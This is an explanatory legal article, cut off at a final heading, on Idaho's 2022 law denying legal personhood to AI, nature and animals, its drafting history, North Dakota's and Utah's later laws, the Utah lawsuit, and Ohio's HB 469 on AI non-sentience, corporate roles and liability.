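# Idaho's 2022 law barring legal personhood for artificial intelligence and its use as a model

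## What Idaho's law says and how it was passed

Idaho Code section 5-346, a two-sentence statute, bars artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects from receiving personhood in Idaho. Governor Brad Little signed it as House Bill 720 on March 31, 2022, and it took effect on July 1. Matthew Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) identifies it as the first law of its kind in the United States. Utah followed in 2024, and *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced similar bills since 2022. A personhood ban is a statute or bill that bars AI, alone or with other nonhuman things, from being a legal person.

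Idaho was the first state to bar legal personhood for artificial intelligence. It is harder to determine whether later states copied its law, and the answer depends on what Idaho's legislators wrote and what they intended.

### Legal persons

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties, a status called legal personhood. An Idaho company, for example, can own a warehouse, lease it out, sue a tenant who stops paying, and owe damages to a visitor hit by its forklift. It pays those damages from its own money, and it still owns the warehouse if every shareholder sells their shares. A company has no body or mind, but people find it useful to give it this status. The law professor Michael Froomkin said in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, "It's convenient to treat a corporation as a person for lots of things."

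The standard definition of a legal person goes back to the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who wrote in 1909 that a person, in the technical legal sense, is a subject of rights and duties, and that having either is enough. Liebman calls this the orthodox theory. It puts no limit on what can qualify, and Gray discussed gods, animals and inanimate things that older legal systems had counted as persons. A legal person therefore need not be human or conscious. A company, for example, is a legal person although it feels nothing. Being human has not always been enough to qualify, since American law mostly classed enslaved people as nonpersons while punishing them for crimes.

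The legal scholar Visa Kurki offers a rival account, the bundle theory, which treats personhood as a cluster of separate "incidents," such as owning property, being able to sue, being liable for harm, and not being property oneself. No single incident is necessary or sufficient. One attraction of the theory is that it fits the legal status of animals, which Gray's definition has trouble accommodating. Cruelty laws protect animals' interests, which on one leading view of rights means that animals have some legal rights, yet judges keep holding that animals are not persons. Kurki's theory allows both, because having a few incidents is not enough to make an animal a person.

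### The two sentences

The section, which appears as *Personhood Status* in the Idaho Code (2023), opens with "Notwithstanding any other provisions of law" and provides that four categories "shall not be granted personhood" in Idaho: "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects." The second sentence is a savings clause, which protects existing arrangements from a statute's effect. It begins "Nothing in this section revokes the status of legal person" and covers municipalities, organizations, corporations and any other "legal or business entity" that Idaho law recognized before July 1, 2022.

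That is the whole law. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 720* (2022) contained no definitions. The law firm Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* still lists section 5-346 among Idaho's AI laws and shows no penalty for it.

Of the four categories, "nonhuman animals" is the clearest. "Environmental elements" presumably covers rivers, lakes, forests and land. "Inanimate objects" is broad enough to include ships, which American law already treats as legal persons. Idaho's law sets no threshold of ability for "artificial intelligence," so it treats a spam filter the same way as a system capable of running a business, and it makes no exception for future systems. Neither of its sentences concerns consciousness, though some later bills elsewhere contain a non-sentience clause, which declares that AI systems are not sentient or conscious.

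"Personhood" is also undefined. It almost certainly means legal personhood, since companies would not have needed protection from a ban on any other kind. Under Gray's definition, one right or one duty is enough to make something a legal person. If Idaho's animal cruelty statute gives dogs even a single right, then by that definition dogs were already persons, and section 5-346 conflicts with the cruelty statute. The legislature is very unlikely to have meant that. A reading closer to Kurki's is more plausible, in which the ban covers the full package of rights and duties but leaves the state free to grant isolated protections or impose isolated duties. It is unclear how many of these would add up to personhood. If Idaho one day required AI systems to carry insurance and let injured people recover from the systems directly, the systems would be persons under Gray's definition but might not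 be under Kurki's.

"Notwithstanding" gives the ban priority over conflicting Idaho law, such as a general definition of "person" elsewhere in the code that someone might interpret to cover software. The ban does not override federal law, and a later Idaho legislature could repeal it or add an exception. In practice, it therefore constrains judges, agencies and local governments. AI Frontiers takes a similar view of all such laws, arguing that because AI systems had no rights to lose, the main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI personhood on their own. The legislature put the section in the code's chapter on "Parties to Actions," among the rules for civil lawsuits. A lawyer could cite that placement to argue that the section only settles who can sue, though its wording is not so limited.

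Two errors recur in accounts of Idaho's law, House Bill 720. The first is citing it as House Bill 469, which is a 2025 Ohio bill. The source list for *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast episode by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives both numbers correctly but calls House Bill 720 "The AI Personhood Prohibition Act." That name does not appear in the bill, whose title begins "An Act Relating to Personhood." The second error is quoting Idaho's law as forbidding a "governmental entity" to grant personhood, which is Utah's wording. This difference helps in tracing influence, because a later bill that contains the phrase uses Utah's language, regardless of which state passed the first ban.

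### From House Bill 647 to House Bill 720

Tammy Nichols, a Republican representative from Middleton, brought the first version to the House State Affairs Committee in mid-February 2022. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 647* (2022) had one operative sentence and no savings clause, and the third item on its list was "animals," with no qualifier. The committee sent it to the floor on February 23 with a recommendation to pass. Two days later, the bill came up for its final reading, and the House returned it to the committee by unanimous consent, according to the history in the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 647* (2022).

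The official history doesn't say why Nichols replaced the bill. Liebman infers that Nichols had noticed two problems with the wording. Human beings are animals, so the bill on its face denied them personhood. A company is arguably an inanimate object, so the bill could have denied companies personhood too. This is a guess, but the replacement fits it closely. On March 1 Nichols presented House Bill 720, which added "nonhuman" before "animals" and the savings clause at the end, and otherwise kept the same text. The savings clause was thus a repair, and the drafting took four days at most.

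The House suspended its rules on March 3 and passed the new bill 50–17, with three members absent. A Senate committee heard it on March 18, and the full Senate passed it 30–5 on March 23. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) records the governor's signature on March 31 and an effective date of July 1, so AI Frontiers wrongly dates enactment to late 2022. Both versions also declared an emergency, which allows a law to take effect early.

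### Water, trees and farm animals

Nichols's main worry was land use. When she introduced the first bill, she told the committee that organizations were seeking personhood for nonhuman things in order to limit access to natural resources, according to an Associated Press story in East Idaho News, *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. She was targeting the rights of nature movement, which seeks legal rights or personhood for rivers, lakes and ecosystems. The movement had already succeeded in New Zealand, which had recognized the Whanganui River as a legal person. In 2019, voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie legal rights so that residents could sue polluters on its behalf, though a federal court later struck the ordinance down.

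Farming was the second concern. Nichols told the Senate committee that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it worried that personhood for animals would interfere with business, and she described "a great push" to give farm animals human rights or personhood. American courts had rejected every such claim, but supporters of the bill knew about the cases. Parrish Miller's *House Bill 720* (2022), an analysis for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a group that rates bills, cited lawsuits on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants and a 2021 order in which a federal magistrate judge treated the offspring of Pablo Escobar's hippos as "interested persons." Miller's case for the bill is almost entirely about animals. It comes closest to an argument about AI when it says that property rights include "the right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology."

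Asked on March 1 whether the push for nonhuman personhood was causing problems in Idaho, Nichols answered that no such efforts existed there and that her bill was "proactive." A colleague then asked for examples of harm from other states, and Liebman, who worked from recordings of the hearings, reports that she gave two. The first was an orangutan that had received personhood in another country and then moved to Florida with the understanding, Nichols said, that it would keep that status. The second, which she called "one of my favorites," was a planned Texas brothel staffed by robots, whose backers "were getting ready to give workers' rights to those robots." The brothel never opened. Even as Nichols described them, neither case involved an American court or legislature granting personhood, and neither involved a harm. Liebman, a critic of the law who chairs an animal-justice program at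 a law school, calls the sponsors' stories about nonhuman personhood apocryphal, but they are weak evidence of a problem even if they are true.

The Senate debate was also loosely argued. Lee Heider, who carried the bill, warned that without it "you could be arrested for chopping down [a] tree," and that kicking a cat could count as kicking a human. Idaho's cruelty statute protects cats without treating them as persons. Senator Grant Burgoyne called the idea of nonhuman personhood "a little too 'woke.'"

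AI Frontiers calls AI "almost an afterthought" in the early bans, and that seems right for Idaho. At the first committee meeting Nichols said, "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences." After that, AI appears mostly in lists, next to trees and bodies of water. Senator James Patrick spoke about machines, but his examples were a tractor and a car, of which he said, "they don't count." In Liebman's account, the brothel robots were the closest anyone came to naming an actual system. There were few other examples to name. No court anywhere had recognized an AI as a person. Only Saudi Arabia's government seemed to have done so, when it announced citizenship for a robot called Sophia in 2017, but it never produced any paperwork. The governor signed Idaho's bill eight months before ChatGPT was released.

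Nichols, the bill's sponsor, has since described the law differently. In *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Sital Kalantry (2025) reports asking Nichols by email why Idaho had acted on AI. Nichols cited natural rights "rooted in human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms," and the confusion that would follow if machines had the same standing in court as humans or corporations. In a first-person 2025 post for the Idaho Freedom Caucus, *AI, States' Rights, and the Most Basic Property Right*, Nichols presents the bill as a sign that Idaho was "ahead of the curve" on AI. These reasons may well be sincere, but they are poor evidence of what moved the legislature in March 2022, because its members were talking about lakes and cows at the time.

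### Senator Stennett's question

At the Senate hearing, Michelle Stennett pointed out that the law already treats corporations as persons, and asked how Nichols reconciled keeping their personhood with refusing it to all other nonhumans. It seemed to Stennett "not consistent." Nichols replied, correctly, that the bill would not interfere with corporate personhood, but did not explain why corporations should be an exception. Stennett raised the objection again on the Senate floor and voted no.

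Stennett's objection does not make the law invalid or contradictory. If the law decides who has legal personhood, a legislature may give it to companies and withhold it from rivers. But the objection does refute the reason supporters kept giving, that personhood belongs to human beings. The Idaho Freedom Foundation had described House Bill 647 as making personhood something "reserved exclusively to human beings." Miller used the same description for House Bill 720, then noted a few lines later that businesses and cities would keep their status. Those two statements cannot both be right. Idaho's abortion law defines an unborn child as an organism "of the species Homo sapiens," and Kalantry argues that legislators applied the same genetic test to AI, then had to treat companies as an unexplained exception. The evidence that they did so is slight, a few public remarks and an email, but the supporters'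 reasoning is flawed whether or not Kalantry is right about its origin.

Nichols could have given a better answer, which Kalantry takes from the legal scholar Jessica Berg, who asks whose interests a grant of personhood would serve. Companies pass this test because people benefit from them. Investors can pool money and limit their losses, and anyone a company injures can sue an entity with assets. Kalantry argues that AI currently fails the test. It has no interests of its own and no money, and if the AI were the legal person, its victims might be left suing an entity with no assets while the developer escaped liability. On this view, Idaho reached a defensible result through an argument that cannot support it. Unlike a flat ban, Berg's test could favor personhood for AI if the facts changed.

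### An Idaho company with software in charge

The savings clause leaves a company's legal status alone, even when the company is hard to tell apart from the AI system that runs it. For example, the owner of a limited liability company that was formed in Boise in 2020 and rents out storage units might turn every decision over to software, which sets the rents, agrees to the leases, pays the electricity bill and instructs a lawyer when a tenant defaults. Under the first sentence of section 5-346, the software is not a person, so it cannot own the units or sue the tenant, but the company can still do both. The ban therefore doesn't affect this business, and a customer injured by a falling door can still sue the company.

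If the owner formed the company in 2024, the clause very probably still protects it. The clause covers entities that Idaho law recognized "as such prior to July 1, 2022," and the likely reading is that this date applies to the kind of company, not the individual company. Otherwise, every business formed in Idaho since that day would lack the protection and would have to argue that it is not an "inanimate object," which would be absurd. Limited liability companies existed in Idaho law before July 2022, so under this reading new ones are safe. But the clause would not protect a new type of entity, such as one that Idaho creates in 2030 for businesses without human managers, which would have to rely on its own statute.

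A company with no human owner is a harder case. Legal scholars have worked out ways to write a company's operating agreement so that software governs it and no human member remains, and Reyes (2021) discusses the general subject as "autonomous corporate personhood." Section 5-346 contains no rule about who may own or manage a company, so whether Idaho would allow such a company depends on its company law. AI Frontiers notes the same gap in personhood bans generally, and suggests that someone might be able to set up a corporation, which is a legal person, and put AI agents, which are not, in charge of it.

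If that worked in Idaho, the software would get most of what personhood would have given it through the company, including property, contracts and access to the courts. A judge could read the two sentences literally and find no conflict, because the company is the person and the software is its tool. The ban would then be easy to avoid. The judge could instead decide that recognizing such a company indirectly grants personhood to AI. That reading would be harder to defend because the savings clause protects corporations without any condition about who runs them.

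Linda Halsey took up this problem in a 2024 Idaho Law Review article, *Why Idaho Should Revisit Its Prohibition of Personhood for AI*. As Liebman summarizes it, Halsey wants Idaho to repeal the AI part of the statute because it conflicts with the corporate personhood of "autonomous corporations," companies that operate through AI. The argument is stronger if a court would adopt the second reading, under which the conflict is real, than if it would adopt the literal one, under which the ban does very little. Repeal would also remove the provision's one clear effect, which is to keep a judge from declaring an AI system a person in its own right. A legislature that wanted to keep that effect and still deal with the storage company could instead regulate who runs companies. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin have since taken this approach, with provisions that would bar AI systems from holding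 corporate office.

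## North Dakota and Utah: the first states to follow

North Dakota and Utah both took up personhood bans within two years of Idaho's. North Dakota's legislators started with Idaho's text but removed the ban. Utah's legislators passed a ban in their own words, and legislators in at least three other states have since copied Utah's wording instead of Idaho's.

### North Dakota's borrowed text

Representative Cole Christensen and eleven co-sponsors introduced North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* in January 2023. As filed, the bill barred "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects, corporations, or governmental entities" from personhood and from "any right personhood entails." It also declared an individual's rights "superior and not equal" to all of these.

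North Dakota's first four items match Idaho's, in the same order and under the same heading, "Personhood status." The savings clause is better evidence of copying. Its list of protected bodies begins "in or of any municipality, organization, corporation" and continues almost exactly as Idaho's does, and two drafters are unlikely to have chosen "in or of" independently. The North Dakota drafter also wrote "animals" without qualification, as Tammy Nichols had in the first Idaho bill. This reintroduced a fault that Idaho had fixed, since the word includes human beings.

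Adding corporations made the problem worse. Idaho's savings clause guards against a strained reading of "inanimate objects," but North Dakota's had to undo an express ban on corporate personhood, and it did so only for entities the state recognized before the act took effect. Under a literal reading, a company formed a week later could not have owned a truck or sued a customer.

In testimony printed with the North Dakota House Human Services Committee's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023), Christensen traced the bill to a World Economic Forum article titled "What if nature became a legal person?" and did not credit Idaho. He had also read an article on AI and patents, which argued that the usual definition of a legal person was probably broad enough to cover an AI inventor. A campaign page for the bill, titled *House Bill 1361*, gave a reason much closer to Nichols's: a "global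 and nationwide push" for the personhood of bodies of water to limit access to natural resources.

AI got more attention in North Dakota than it had in Idaho. Lisa Pulkrabek, a resident, asked for "a preemptive law" in case machines worked out that they were smarter than people and wanted rights. Richard Jensen, an electrical engineer, argued that if an AI system causes harm and there is "no person and bank account to sue," its builder escapes the consequences. He also wanted the savings clause removed, so that companies would lose their personhood too. A lobbyist for the North Dakota Family Alliance said that a federal judge had overturned a California tribe's grant of personhood to the Klamath River, apparently confusing it with Toledo's ordinance on Lake Erie.

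### A definition in place of the ban

The House committee voted 12–1 to recommend the bill unchanged. At the Senate hearing on March 6, the North Dakota Catholic Conference opposed it and the Greater North Dakota Chamber, a business group, was neutral. Two days later the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the whole text with an amendment to the state code's general definition of "person." The most likely reason was concern about how the bill treated companies. Christensen had already offered to let the House committee remove corporations and agencies from the bill, and the Senate hearing had dealt with contracts and legal obligations.

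The enacted version, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023), defines a person as an individual, an organization, a government, a political subdivision or a government agency. It excludes "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object." The House approved the bill 85–5 and the Senate 47–0, and it took effect on April 12, 2023, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *2023 North Dakota Century Code Title Summaries* (2023). The definition keeps Idaho's list of exclusions but drops the phrase "shall not be granted." It needed no savings clause because it expressly counts organizations and governments as persons.

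Defining "person" to exclude AI systems does less than banning AI personhood. If a North Dakota statute lets "any person" apply for a permit, a judge cannot read "person" to include an AI system. But if a lawyer argues that an AI system can own property under the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, the judge has no statutory word to interpret. The definition doesn't settle that question, though a judge would probably take it as a strong hint. The definition also doesn't stop the legislature from giving AI systems a particular right by name.

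For this reason, Liebman leaves North Dakota out of his study and treats Idaho and Utah as the only two states with such statutes. He sets aside laws that define "person" on three grounds: they usually include things rather than exclude them, they guide interpretation rather than lay down substantive rules, and legislators did not write them with animals, nature or AI in mind. Only the ground about interpretation fits North Dakota's law, because its second sentence does nothing but exclude, and its targets are animals, nature and AI. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, a June 2026 opinion piece in The Regulatory Review, counts North Dakota as the second state with a ban. Its author, Tony Rost, runs an organization called The Harder Problem. Nobody disputes the law's text, only whether to count it. Liebman's narrower count is better for predicting what a court could do, and Rost's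 is better for tracking what legislators wanted.

Many people missed the North Dakota law. In spring 2024, *Utah Goes Up Against "Nature Rights"*, a Mind Matters article that welcomed Utah's ban, listed Ohio, Florida and Idaho as the states that had acted earlier. Debele's *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Earth Law Center, which supports rights of nature, listed the same three states. Florida's 2020 law predates Idaho's, but it only stops local governments from giving legal rights to parts of the natural environment and does not cover AI.

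### Utah's eleven categories

Utah Representative Walt Brooks, a Republican, introduced House Bill 249 in January 2024. The enacted text, *Legal Personhood* (2024) in the Utah Code, bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to eleven categories of things or recognizing it in them. The first is artificial intelligence and the second is inanimate objects. The next seven are land, bodies of water, real property (buildings and other fixtures), plants, weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. The last two are nonhuman animals and all other nonhuman living things, including fungi and bacteria.

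The definitions that precede the ban do not include one for artificial intelligence, though some are very thorough. The definition of a body of water, for example, covers natural and man-made bodies, whether still or flowing.

Little of the wording in Utah's law comes from Idaho's. Both laws open with a "notwithstanding" phrase, which is standard drafting, and both cover AI, inanimate objects and nonhuman animals. Utah's law omits "environmental elements" and the savings clause, the two parts of Idaho's text distinctive enough to trace. Brooks told a House committee that a constituent had suggested the bill, and Utah may well have taken the idea from Idaho, directly or through that constituent.

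For a judge, the most important new words in Utah's law are "nor recognize," which rule out two arguments that could be made under Idaho's. Suppose a foreign court has declared an ape or an AI system to be a legal person, and its guardian asks an American judge to honor that status. Nichols had warned Idaho's legislators about a case of this kind, the orangutan that moved to Florida, but a lawyer in Idaho could still argue that honoring a status is different from granting it. A judge there could also conclude that the common law already treats something as a person and that the court is only acknowledging this.

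Idaho's provision also doesn't specify who is barred from granting personhood. Utah's definition of "governmental entity" covers courts, the legislature, the legislative bodies of local governments, and any other state or local body that can make rules or decide cases. A Utah judge therefore cannot argue that the ban applies only to city councils. Including the legislature has little practical effect, because a later legislature can amend the chapter.

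Utah's law also defines legal personhood, which Idaho's left undefined, as "the legal rights and obligations of an individual" or those "of a person other than an individual." It denies AI both, but the second part of the definition matters more. Few people propose giving software the legal position of a human being, and the more practical proposals would give it something like the position of a company.

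Without a savings clause, Utah's law is less clear than Idaho's about whether corporations remain legal persons. Corporations are not among the eleven categories, but "an inanimate object" could be read to include them, a strained reading that is also possible in Idaho. Elsewhere the Utah code defines "person" to include corporations, but the ban applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law." Kalantry, in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, reads the phrase "a person other than an individual" as keeping corporate personhood in place. The phrase only presupposes that such persons exist, but that should be enough for any sensible judge, since the definition would otherwise refer to nothing.

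### The elephant, the cows and the Great Salt Lake

Brooks told the committee that he laughed at the idea at first, because it seemed silly to have to identify what a person is. Then he searched for the term online and concluded that "attorneys and environmentalists" were "arming themselves" with it. His examples, none of which involved AI, were a river in Brazil with legal personhood, an elephant called Happy whose lawyers had tried to get her out of the Bronx Zoo, and dairy cows, whose insemination he said activists would call sexual harassment. Brooks later told Kalantry that AI might come to show human-like features, but that "basic principles suggest they are not people."

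Six residents spoke against the bill at that hearing. Nan Seymour of Save Our Great Salt Lake, a group that wants legal personhood for the shrinking lake, said the bill "obstructs a globally proven path to restoration and public safety." Sadie Braddock, a master's student, cited a statewide survey in which 60 percent of Utahns somewhat or strongly supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the lake. Nichols had conceded that no one in Idaho was seeking personhood for anything, whereas the Utah bill shut down an active local campaign.

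The Utah House passed the bill 58–11, with six members not voting, and the Senate passed it 19–6 without debate, with four not voting. Governor Spencer Cox signed it in March, and it took effect on May 1, 2024. By Liebman's count, Republicans in Idaho and Utah voted 162–5 for the bans, and Democrats voted 34–3 against them.

### Must a person be human?

Liebman's main criticism is that the bans fit neither of the leading theories of legal personhood. Utah's definition, which refers to "rights and obligations," resembles Gray's orthodox theory, in which a single right or duty makes something a person. It therefore conflicts with animal cruelty law, as Idaho's ban does. Utah also allows a pet to be the beneficiary of a trust, which in one sense makes the pet the owner of the money.

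Kurki's bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of separate incidents, so a judge applying it must ask how many incidents the ban covers. A ban on even one would conflict with the cruelty and pet-trust laws, which the legislature left in force. A ban on only the complete set would forbid almost nothing, since a small child lacks several incidents and is still a person. The ban might instead cover however many incidents are enough for personhood, but nobody knows how many that is. Liebman asks whether a judge could give a sentient robot a right to a power source but not a right to own property, or whether a city could tax AI if it gave AI no rights. He calls the statutes "hopelessly vague" on such questions.

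The statutes are vague, but much of the vagueness comes from the concept of personhood. Kurki holds that there is no exact border between persons and nonpersons, so any statute that used the word would leave some cases unclear, and courts routinely apply imprecise words. The bundle theory also suits the Utah debate better than Liebman allows. Senator Michael Kennedy, who supported the bill, said that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person, and Brooks said something similar about lakes and streams. Kurki's theory makes that position coherent, although it is a contradiction in Gray's terms.

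The sponsors' simpler answer was that "person" should mean "human being." Brooks said his bill "identifies personhood as a human being. And that's it." Liebman objects that this only lists the members of a category and doesn't explain what they have in common. Some scholars do explain it. Richard Cupp, for example, ties personhood to the human capacity to make rules and enter a social contract. Infants lack that capacity, but Cupp replies that they belong to a kind of being that has it. Liebman thinks this brings the argument back to species membership. Corporations, which Michelle Stennett had raised in Idaho, are the more basic problem. When opponents of Utah's bill brought them up, Kennedy answered that corporations "have not been granted personhood," which is wrong under Utah's own code. Courts in New York and Oregon have used a more defensible definition, which covers human beings and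 the entities that human law creates. That definition includes corporations, but it also leaves lawmakers free to create a new kind of entity for AI, so it can't show that AI must be excluded.

The genetic test that Kalantry sees behind the bans would include embryos but exclude AI. Brooks told Kalantry that "pre-birth entities are persons." Some people argue instead that an embryo should be a legal person because it has the potential to become one, but the same reasoning might apply to an AI system that could one day share human characteristics.

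### The suit against Utah's law

The Nonhuman Rights Project, the group behind the case of Happy the elephant, sued Utah in state court on January 29, 2025, together with Joel Ban, a Salt Lake City lawyer. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) relies on four provisions of the Utah constitution and argues mainly from the separation of powers. According to the complaint, judges have always created and abolished rights under the common law, which Utah adopted in 1898, and the new law stops them from considering whether anything nonhuman has rights. It calls this an attempt "to mandate legal conclusions." Davis explained in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* that the group was asking the court only to restore judges' power to decide whether any animal has rights, not to decide that question itself.

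This argument is hard to win. Legislatures routinely replace common-law rules with statutes, and the complaint concedes that the legislature may "create, define, and modernize the law." The plaintiffs therefore had to show that a ban on a whole class of legal persons, which looks a lot like a new rule, is something else.

In its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025), the Office of the Utah Attorney General replied that the law "merely codifies" an old principle, which reserves personhood for humans and for entities "explicitly recognized by both the legislature and common law." This differs from what Brooks had said, because the state's lawyers accepted that some persons are not human and that the common law has a part in recognizing them.

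Most of the dispute, though, was over whether the plaintiffs could sue. They did not claim that the law had injured them personally, but relied on a Utah doctrine that let a suitable group bring a case of great public importance. They pointed out that Brooks had cited their elephant case as a reason for the bill. The state answered that other people had more at stake, such as a family fighting over a will that leaves money to a pet. It also noted that a new statute, Senate Bill 203, would abolish this kind of standing on May 7, 2025.

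The trial court dismissed the case on May 8. Liebman says the ground was justiciability, meaning whether a court may hear a dispute at all, but does not say whether Senate Bill 203 played a part. The dismissal left the constitutional question undecided, and the state itself has said that someone in a pet-trust dispute could raise it again. Rost's June 2026 piece describes the suit as pending, but that is probably out of date, since Liebman's article of the same year reports the dismissal and there seem to be no reports of an appeal.

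### The spread of Utah's list

In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, approved an initiative giving the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, Representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill to outlaw legal status for nonhuman entities, describing it as a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda." The motive was the same as for Idaho's bill, but the text came from Utah. According to The Regulatory Review, bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri use Utah's eleven categories and definitions. Rost listed all three as pending in June 2026.

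Three later bills also bar personhood for weather and "astronomical objects," so the wording was plainly copied. It is less clear who organized this. Rost mentions that advocates commonly circulate model legislation, but names no group behind these bills. Utah's list may simply have been easier to reuse, because it included definitions and named the officials it bound. Copying it also added AI to bills in states where the dispute was about a river. Missouri's legislators have gone further, with separate bills that would declare AI systems non-sentient.

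## The bills of 2025 and 2026 aimed at AI itself

Since 2025, legislators in Missouri, Ohio, Oklahoma, Wisconsin, Tennessee and Kentucky have proposed measures that cover AI but not the rivers and farm animals that had worried Idaho's legislature. Besides banning personhood, the longer measures declare AI non-sentient, bar AI systems from marrying, serving as company officers or owning property, and make people and companies liable for the harm AI systems cause. Ohio's House Bill 469 does all of this.

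### Ohio's twelve sections

Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican representative from Licking County, introduced *H. B. No. 469* in the Ohio General Assembly on September 23, 2025. The bill would add twelve sections to the state code, while Idaho's law added one.

Idaho left "artificial intelligence" undefined. Claggett's bill defines it as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces outputs through data-driven algorithms, rules-based logic or other computation. Evans (2025) reported in *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* that Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity and privacy center at Cleveland State University, pointed out that spellcheck and GPS navigation would fit this definition. Such breadth is harmless in Idaho, because denying personhood to a spellchecker harms no one. It matters much more in the Ohio bill, which attaches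 duties and liability to the same definition.

The bill defines "person" as a human being or any entity that Ohio law recognizes as having legal personhood, and it excludes AI systems. Companies therefore keep their status without a savings clause. The bill also has no cutoff date like Idaho's, so nobody could argue that a new company has less protection than an old one.

The non-sentience clause declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under Ohio law. The same section bars anyone from granting them legal personhood or considering them conscious or self-aware. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a forum analysis, reports that searches of Ohio and federal law for "consciousness," "self-awareness" and "nonsentient entities" found nothing relevant, so the clause doesn't seem to answer any existing rule. It could still block protections that a personhood ban would leave in place. If an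 Ohio city banned training methods that distress AI systems, a personhood ban would not clearly stop it, because the ordinance would protect AI systems without making them persons, as cruelty laws do for cats. But a judge required to treat every AI system as nonsentient could hardly find that anyone had broken the ordinance.

Any attempt to marry an AI system would be void. *The Late Show* mocked Claggett for this provision, and he admits it is the "amusing" part of the bill. He says it is meant to keep AI systems from gaining a spouse's powers, such as making medical or financial decisions for someone else. The provision adds little to the personhood ban, because something that is not a person could not validly marry anyway. It also wouldn't stop a human spouse from asking a chatbot whether to approve an operation and following its advice.

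The ban on AI systems serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" addresses a gap in Idaho's law. If the storage company run by software were in Dayton instead of Boise, the owner could not validly appoint the software as its manager. But the owner could keep the title of manager and let the software continue setting rents and choosing which tenants to sue, because the ban only covers holding the position. Another section would make that riskier by requiring owners to maintain "proper oversight" of systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. Failure to supervise may count as negligence.

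AI systems could not own property either. Whatever they generate or manage would belong to "the person responsible for" their development, deployment or operation, and those may be three different parties. If one company writes a trading program, a brokerage offers it and a customer runs it, the bill does not settle who owns the profit, though their contracts probably would.

### Who pays for the harm

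Under the bill, an AI system could not be liable. The "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" would be responsible for harm, whether through proper use or misuse. Developers and manufacturers would be liable for defects in design, construction or instructions, but not for misuse alone. Claggett told Evans that if a company's software is correct, "we're not gonna blame them for somebody misusing their software."

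The bill's definitions cast some doubt on that promise. An "owner" is anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. A company that creates a chatbot is therefore its owner as well as its developer, and someone hurt by another person's misuse of the chatbot could try to sue the company as owner. The company would answer that it had not "directed or employed" the chatbot on that occasion. The company's reading is probably the better one, but the drafter could have avoided the argument by leaving out "creates".

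TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI firms, called the liability provisions "an existential risk" for developers and argued that product liability law already covers negligent or defective design. Scott disputed the second claim because the law generally does not treat software as tangible personal property and so leaves it outside product liability. The bill makes developers liable "consistent with principles of product liability." If those principles do not cover software, the bill either extends them to it, which would be its biggest change, or changes very little. Scott thought that extending them would be a "significant burden" for any software company and could be prohibitive for open-source developers, for whom he wanted an exemption. Froomkin told SAN that in some states it is unclear whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and that "the liability rules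 are really different." Settling that question would help injured people more than a personhood ban would, since no state now treats chatbots as persons.

The bill also deals with the corporate veil, the rule that a company's debts are normally not its owners' debts. Suppose an AI firm puts its delivery robots into a subsidiary with $5,000 in the bank, and a robot breaks someone's hip. The injured person could sue the parent firm after showing that someone had intentionally underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages. Using a corporate structure to obscure or deflect liability would also be grounds for suing the parent, as would directly controlling the AI while hiding behind layers of companies. A firm could not avoid liability merely by labeling its system "aligned," "ethically trained" or "value locked."

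Other duties have no obvious enforcer. Developers, manufacturers and owners must "prioritize safety mechanisms," and owners or developers must report serious incidents to "the relevant authorities," but the bill names no authority and sets no fine. In *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, Meeker (2025) expected no direct fiscal effect on the state. Scott found the safety duty too abstract and wanted companies to disclose how they had modeled risk during development.

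### Claggett's two reasons

Claggett's first reason is religious. He told Evans that humans are made in the image of God, the "imago dei," and that a synthetic intelligence is fundamentally different no matter how well people develop it. He also said that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human." His bill is meant to define what "will forever and always be non-sentient."

The second reason is that Claggett wants judges to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind." Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, supported the bill for the same reason. He described a company that deploys an AI system, sees it cause harm, and then disclaims responsibility for its "AI agent."

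These reasons support different laws. If personhood depends on being made in the image of God, no improvement in software could justify it, and a permanent ban makes sense. But companies are not made in God's image either, and the bill counts them as persons, so Michelle Stennett's objection to Idaho's law applies here too. Claggett could reply that the people behind a company answer for what it does. That reply restates the second reason, which depends on how the law assigns liability. The second reason would be much weaker if, for example, a state let an AI system be sued only when its developer also remained liable.

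It is reasonable to fear that companies will blame their AI systems to avoid liability, but a personhood ban is only a small part of the answer. No American court or legislature has made an AI system a legal person, so a company cannot now escape a lawsuit by arguing that its AI system is the responsible party. The ban would preserve that situation, while the sections on supervision, defects and underfunded subsidiaries would change what an injured person could do.

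### Three hearings, then nothing

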